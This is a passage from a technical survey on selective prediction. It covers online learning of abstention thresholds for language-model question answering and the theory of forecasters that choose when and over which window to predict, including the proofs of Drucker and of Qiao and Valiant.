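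They also changed the questions during the stream. One test used 15,000 questions from TriviaQA, then 15,000 from Natural Questions. The standard bandit algorithm's selective risk rose sharply after the change, but ExAUL controlled its selective risk at a target of 10%. It also adapted when the two sources alternated every 3,000 questions or changed gradually. In tests that switched between general and medical questions, ExAUL's selective risk stayed close to the target, though it abstained more often after a switch to medical questions.

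In a more adversarial test, another language model saw ExAUL's earlier decisions and was told to pick questions from a list that would cause wrong answers and needless abstentions. At first it chose only hard questions, which made ExAUL abstain more. The attacker then mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. ExAUL still kept the selective risk below the 20% target over 15,000 rounds. This attacker was far weaker than the one in the theorem, because it knew neither the algorithm nor the confidence scores and could choose only from the list.

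In a simulated dialogue, a language model asked questions about a passage and moved on to a new one after at most ten questions. GPT-5.4 was wrong about 19% of the time when it answered every question. With ExAUL, the selective risk fell steadily to about 11% after 15,000 questions, against a target of 10%.

### When no threshold is good enough

ExAUL sets the confidence threshold, but it can't improve the confidence scores. For GPT-5.4 on Natural Questions, 44.5% of answers had the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. Every threshold below 1 accepts all of these answers, so no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong. ExAUL therefore moves towards always abstaining when the target is below 14.8%.

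The measured selective risk can remain above the target even then. Suppose ExAUL gives 200 answers before it stops answering, and 30 of them are wrong. A 5% target allows 10 errors, so ExAUL has made 20 too many, a negligible violation over 30,000 rounds. But the selective risk is 15% and can't fall unless ExAUL gives more answers. As Lee, Jung and Park note, the theorem still holds in such cases, but its bound on selective risk is no longer useful.

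Learning is also slower when the quality of the confidence score changes during the stream. When Lee, Jung and Park switched to a different score halfway through, the selective risk stayed fairly close to the target but was sometimes above it after 30,000 rounds. Extending the test to 180,000 rounds brought the risk closer to the target.

### An average over easy and hard questions

In another test, Lee, Jung and Park varied the share of questions from each source over 60,000 rounds, with a target of 10%. They either mixed the sources throughout or put all the TriviaQA questions first. The table gives the selective risk for different shares of Natural Questions.

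| Order and model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| TriviaQA first, GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| TriviaQA first, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

ExAUL met the target error rate whenever most questions came from TriviaQA, but exceeded it in seven of the eight cases where most came from Natural Questions. The theorem allows these overruns because its bound on the violation over 60,000 rounds is about 0.053 per round.

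The error rate for each source barely depended on the mix. ExAUL was wrong in about 16% to 21% of its answers to Natural Questions and 5% to 7% of its answers to TriviaQA. Lee, Jung and Park conclude that the overruns reflect the difficulty of the questions and not a failure of the learner. But people who asked the harder questions had an error rate well above 10% even when the overall rate was 7%, because the many easy questions lowered the average.

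### Guarantees for each group

One remedy is to run a separate copy of ExAUL for each group of questions, but each group then needs enough data of its own, as with separate batch certificates. For a group with 3,000 questions, the bound on the violation is about 0.24 per round, which is too weak to be useful. Separate copies also can't make up for poor confidence scores. With a 10% target, a copy for Natural Questions would push GPT-5.4 towards never answering those questions, because the model's most confident answers there are wrong 14.8% of the time.

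Ramalingam and colleagues show how to control the miss rate for many groups at once, even against an adversary, and the user can define the groups in any way. They analyze and test a version of adaptive conformal inference for this purpose. The method controls misses among all rounds in a group, so if a set containing every label counts as an abstention, the selective risk within the group can still be much higher than the miss rate.

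### Guarantees at every moment

An average over the whole stream can also stay on target during a period in which nearly every answer is wrong. Suppose a system with a 10% target has given 20,000 answers, of which 5% were wrong. It could get the next 1,111 answers wrong and still meet the target. OnlineSCI with a constant step of 0.005 stops answering after at most 223 wrong answers in a row, however low its threshold is when the bad period starts.

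Stronger guarantees that hold at every moment require assumptions about the data. Hultberg and colleagues' method keeps the true error rate of a prediction set below the target at every moment, with high probability, as the calibration data accumulate. If the user instead recalculates an ordinary certificate for a fixed sample size after every new example, the true error rate will typically exceed the target infinitely often. The method avoids this with a slightly larger safety margin, which shrinks in proportion to √(ln ln n / n) for n examples, and they prove that no faster rate works. But it assumes i.i.d. calibration data, and it covers distribution shift only if the user knows the exact density ratio.

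In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) consider a system that changes its own data by updating its policy. They aim to keep the risk of each new policy below a target with high probability. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds and assumes that the situations the system faces are i.i.d. The system also needs a fallback policy that the user already knows to be safe. Abstaining could serve as that fallback if declining to act does no harm.

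## Can a forecaster that chooses when to predict do without assumptions about the data?

A forecaster can have a small expected error on an arbitrary sequence, without any benchmark, if it can choose what to forecast. A separate line of research, also called "selective prediction", studies this problem. The forecaster watches a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and must predict, exactly once, the average of the next numbers. It chooses when to predict and how many numbers the prediction covers (the window). An adversary may choose the sequence but must fix it in advance.

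In *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, Qiao and Valiant (2019) give the example of someone who must forecast the stock market's average return at some point in the next n days, but can choose when to forecast and which future period to cover. The expected error approaches zero as n grows, whatever the market does, as long as daily changes are bounded and don't depend on the forecast. Drucker (2011) introduced this problem for sequences of zeros and ones, as the "density prediction game", in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*.

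### The algorithm

Suppose the sequence has n = 2^k numbers. Drucker's forecaster does the following:

1. It picks a window length at random from the k options 1, 2, 4, and so on up to n/2.
2. It divides the sequence into blocks twice as long as the window and picks one of them at random.
3. It watches the first half of that block and predicts that the second half will have the same average.

With a window of 64 days, 1,024 daily numbers divide into eight blocks of 128. If the forecaster picks the fourth, it watches days 385 to 448 and predicts that days 449 to 512 will have the same average.

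Qiao and Valiant prove that if the whole sequence has average μ, the expected squared error is at most

4μ(1 − μ)/k.

This is at most 1/k, which is 0.1 for 1,024 numbers. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of up to 0.25, so the bound is an improvement when k is above 4, which requires more than 16 numbers.

The proof is by induction on k. With k = 1 there are two numbers, and the forecaster predicts that the second will equal the first. Two numbers between 0 and 1 with average μ differ by at most 2μ and by at most 2(1 − μ), so the squared error is at most 4μ(1 − μ).

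For a longer sequence, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages of its two halves. With probability 1/k, the forecaster picks the longest window and has a squared error of (μ₁ − μ₂)². Otherwise its block lies in one of the halves, each equally likely, and it behaves exactly as it would if that half were the whole sequence. By the bound for k − 1, the expected squared error is then at most

(2μ₁(1 − μ₁) + 2μ₂(1 − μ₂)) / (k − 1).

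This happens with probability (k − 1)/k, which cancels the k − 1. Adding the two parts gives

(1/k) · [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + 2μ₁(1 − μ₁) + 2μ₂(1 − μ₂)] = (1/k) · [2(μ₁ + μ₂) − (μ₁ + μ₂)²].

Since μ₁ + μ₂ = 2μ, the right side is 4μ(1 − μ)/k.

### Why no sequence is unpredictable at every scale

If all the numbers are zeros and ones, each inequality in this proof is an equality. An adversary who has to place 512 ones among 1,024 numbers therefore can't change the expected error by rearranging them. The order only determines which window lengths are hard to predict. This table gives the average squared error for different window lengths:

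| Sequence of 1,024 zeros and ones | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 to 256, added up | 512 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin tosses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 512 zeros, then 512 ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Qiao and Valiant's hard sequence | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Individual coin tosses are impossible to predict, but the average of 512 tosses is almost certain to be close to one half. To make long averages unpredictable, the adversary needs long runs of similar numbers, which make the averages over short windows easy to predict. The errors for all ten window lengths add up to at most 1, and the forecaster picks a length at random, so its expected error is a tenth of that sum, or at most 0.1.

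Drucker originally proved the limit differently. His proof starts with the average of the whole sequence, then takes the average of a random half, then of a random half of that, and so on down to a single number. At each step, the average is as likely to rise as to fall by the same amount. The squares of these changes therefore add up, on average, to the squared distance between the first average and the final number, which is at most 1. So if the halves differ a lot at some scales, they can't differ much at the others. *Chasing Ghosts* (2014) limits regret using the related fact that every long enough bounded sequence is locally repetitive.

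### What the forecaster must be free to choose

The guarantee depends on choosing both the time and the window. Qiao and Valiant show that the expected squared error can stay at 1/64 or more, however long the sequence, under any of these restrictions:

- **The time is fixed.** The adversary tosses a coin and makes all later numbers 0 or all of them 1.
- **The window length is fixed.** The adversary divides the sequence into blocks half as long as the window and tosses a coin for each block. Every window then contains a whole block that the forecaster hasn't seen.
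- **The window must include everything that remains.** The adversary again fills each block by a coin toss, but the blocks make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the sequence. Whenever the forecaster stops, one unseen block makes up a large share of what is left.

The adversary must also be oblivious, meaning that it fixes the data before any forecasts are made. If it could see the forecast first, it could supply only zeros after a forecast above one half and only ones otherwise, which would make the squared error at least 0.25. A stock market forecast could lose its guarantee this way if traders acted on it.

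### How slowly the error falls

A squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.32, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1. Halving the bound on the squared error requires squaring the length of the sequence, from 1,024 numbers to about a million. For daily stock returns, that means going from about four years of data to over 4,000 years.

Drucker asked whether a different strategy could work on much shorter sequences. Qiao and Valiant showed that none can. They constructed a random sequence on which every forecaster has an expected squared error of at least 1/(64k). The construction starts with the whole sequence as one block with a value of one half, then repeatedly splits each block in half and moves each half's value randomly up or down. The moves have the same typical size at every level, and the final values are all 0 or 1. Any window contains a block that the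 forecaster hasn't seen and that is at least a quarter as long as the window. The random move for that block alone makes the window's average uncertain enough to prove the bound.

For 1,024 numbers, this minimum is 0.0016, far below the 0.1 that the algorithm guarantees. But it still means that no forecaster can guarantee precise forecasts for sequences of realistic length, since guaranteeing a typical error of one percentage point would take at least about 10^47 numbers.

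The lower bound also applies to forecasters who watch the data before choosing a window, so reacting to the data can improve the error by at most a constant factor. *Worst-Case Analysis for Randomly Collected Data* (Chen, Valiant and Valiant, 2019) kept the random windows but used an optimized weighted average of the past numbers. This reduced the worst-case error to between a third and a half of the simple rule's, but the error still shrank only like 1/log n. *Faster Algorithms and Constant Lower Bounds for the Worst-Case Expected Error* (Brown-Cohen, 2021) gives faster ways to compute such weights.

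### Waiting for a safe moment

Predicting a single number requires an assumption, since the sequence could be coin tosses. Drucker studies a weak assumption, using the example of a frog that needs one car-free minute to cross a road. Suppose the share of minutes with a car, counted from the start, keeps returning to about 10% or less, however long the frog waits. The cars may otherwise follow any pattern fixed in advance. The frog can then cross safely with a probability as close to 90% as it likes.

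Roughly, the frog keeps a score that rises by 1 after each minute without a car and falls by 9 after each car, but never below zero. It picks a random minute and crosses then with a probability proportional to the score. If it doesn't cross, it starts again with a longer stretch.

On any fixed sequence, the frog's chance of being hit is at most slightly above 10%, whether or not the assumption holds. The strategy needs the assumption only to guarantee that the frog eventually crosses, because the frog may wait forever if the assumption is false.

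### Choosing a rule as well as a window

Qiao and Valiant prove that the forecasting algorithm can also predict the lowest error rate that any rule in a class will have in the window, with an expected squared error of at most 4/k, however large the class is. But this forecast doesn't identify the best rule.

In selective learning, the learner picks a window and tries to find one good rule to label everything in it. The excess risk is the rule's error rate in the window minus the best rule's error rate there.

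An adversary can exploit a learner that always uses the rule that did best in the preceding block. Suppose one rule alternates between right and wrong answers, another between two right and two wrong, and a third between four right and four wrong. After the first two examples, the second and third rules both have perfect records. If a tiny difference in loss favours the second, the learner picks that rule, which then gets the next two examples wrong. With enough rules of this kind, the same thing happens at every scale.

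Qiao and Valiant (2021), in *Exponential Weights Algorithms for Selective Learning*, solve this problem by learning from a stretch of data much longer than the window. Their algorithm divides the stretch into window-length blocks and runs exponential weights over the rules, treating each block as one round. It then uses a randomly chosen block as its window.

A longer stretch gives exponential weights more rounds to learn from, but the best rule for the whole stretch may do worse in the window than the best rule for the window alone. This gap can't be large at every scale, because the lowest achievable error rate can't fall, on average, as the blocks get longer, and it never exceeds 1.

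For N rules and a sequence of n examples, the expected excess risk is of order (log log N + log log n)/log n. Adding rules hardly raises it, but making it small takes a very long sequence. With ten rules and about a million examples, the explicit bound in the proof is still 50 percentage points. With 2^100 examples, the bound is 14 points for ten rules and 18 for a million rules.

Some infinite classes cannot be learned in this way, even if their VC dimension is 1. Against the midpoint adversary, any blood-test threshold the learner picks is wrong half the time on average, while some other threshold fits every label in the window. The excess risk is therefore 50% for sequences of any length.

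The problem becomes much easier if the class is finite and one of its rules fits every label. The learner can pick one round at random and predict its label with a random rule from those that fit all earlier labels. Each label eliminates the remaining rules that got it wrong, so a large share of them can be wrong in only a few rounds. With N rules and n rounds, the expected error is therefore at most ln(N)/n, which is 0.0007% for 1,000 rules and a million rounds.

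### When only some times are allowed

A forecaster often can't choose freely when to predict. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) gives the example of weather forecasts, which people want mainly when they have outdoor plans. In the paper's model, the forecaster may start a forecast only at certain times, which it knows in advance and which divide the sequence into blocks.

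The smallest possible error depends on how similar the block lengths are, which Liu and Qiao measure by the approximate uniformity, U. This is the largest ratio, over all runs of consecutive blocks, of the run's total length to the length of its longest block. For 1,000 blocks of equal length, U is 1,000. For blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, U is less than 2, because the longest block in any run is longer than all the others together.

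With these doubling lengths, the error never approaches zero. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin for each block and fills it with zeros or ones. Every forecast starts at the beginning of a block, so the forecaster knows nothing about the numbers in its window. However long the window is, a single block makes up at least a quarter of it. That block's coin toss has a variance of 1/4, so it adds at least (1/4)² × 1/4 = 1/64 to the expected squared error. This bound stays the same however many blocks there are, although twenty already contain about a million numbers.

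Having many permitted times isn't enough either. The block lengths 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1 have a U of 3. Placing a block of length 9 between two copies of this pattern, then one of length 27 between two copies of the result, and so on, keeps U at 3. After ten levels there are 2,047 permitted times among 59,049 numbers, but the worst-case expected squared error is still at least 1/144.

When U is large, Liu and Qiao merge short neighbouring blocks into longer ones of similar length, then use a version of Drucker's algorithm. This gives an error of order 1/log U. U is usually large when the permitted times are chosen at random. For example, if each of a million times is permitted with probability 1%, U is almost certainly at least 360.

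U doesn't determine the best possible error exactly. The general lower bound is the larger of 1/(16U²) and a term of order 1/log m, where m is the number of blocks. For some patterns of block lengths, a forecaster can achieve an error of order 1/U, which is much smaller than 1/log U. Finding a measure that determines the best possible error for every pattern is an open problem.

### Compared with abstaining on individual inputs

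Unlike a regret bound, the forecasting guarantee limits the error itself. But it covers only one forecast of an average, made at a time the forecaster chooses, so someone who needs a diagnosis for a particular patient can't use it.

A forecaster could make one forecast in every stretch of 1,024 numbers. Each forecast would cover a window of about 102 numbers on average, or 10% of the stream. The guarantee holds only on average over the forecaster's random choices, so an individual forecast can be completely wrong.

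The forecaster's guarantee also doesn't make it safe for a classifier to answer whenever the forecast is for no errors. Suppose each number records whether the classifier is wrong (1) or right (0) about an input, and it gets 512 inputs right and then 512 wrong. It answers only in windows where the forecaster predicts no errors. With a window of 256 or less, this forecast is always correct. The forecaster picks a window of 512 a tenth of the time, and then every answer is wrong. Because this window is so long, it accounts for two-thirds of all answers over many such sequences. The expected squared error is 0.1, which meets the guarantee, but the selective risk (the share of answers that are wrong) is 67%, compared with 50% if the classifier had answered every input.
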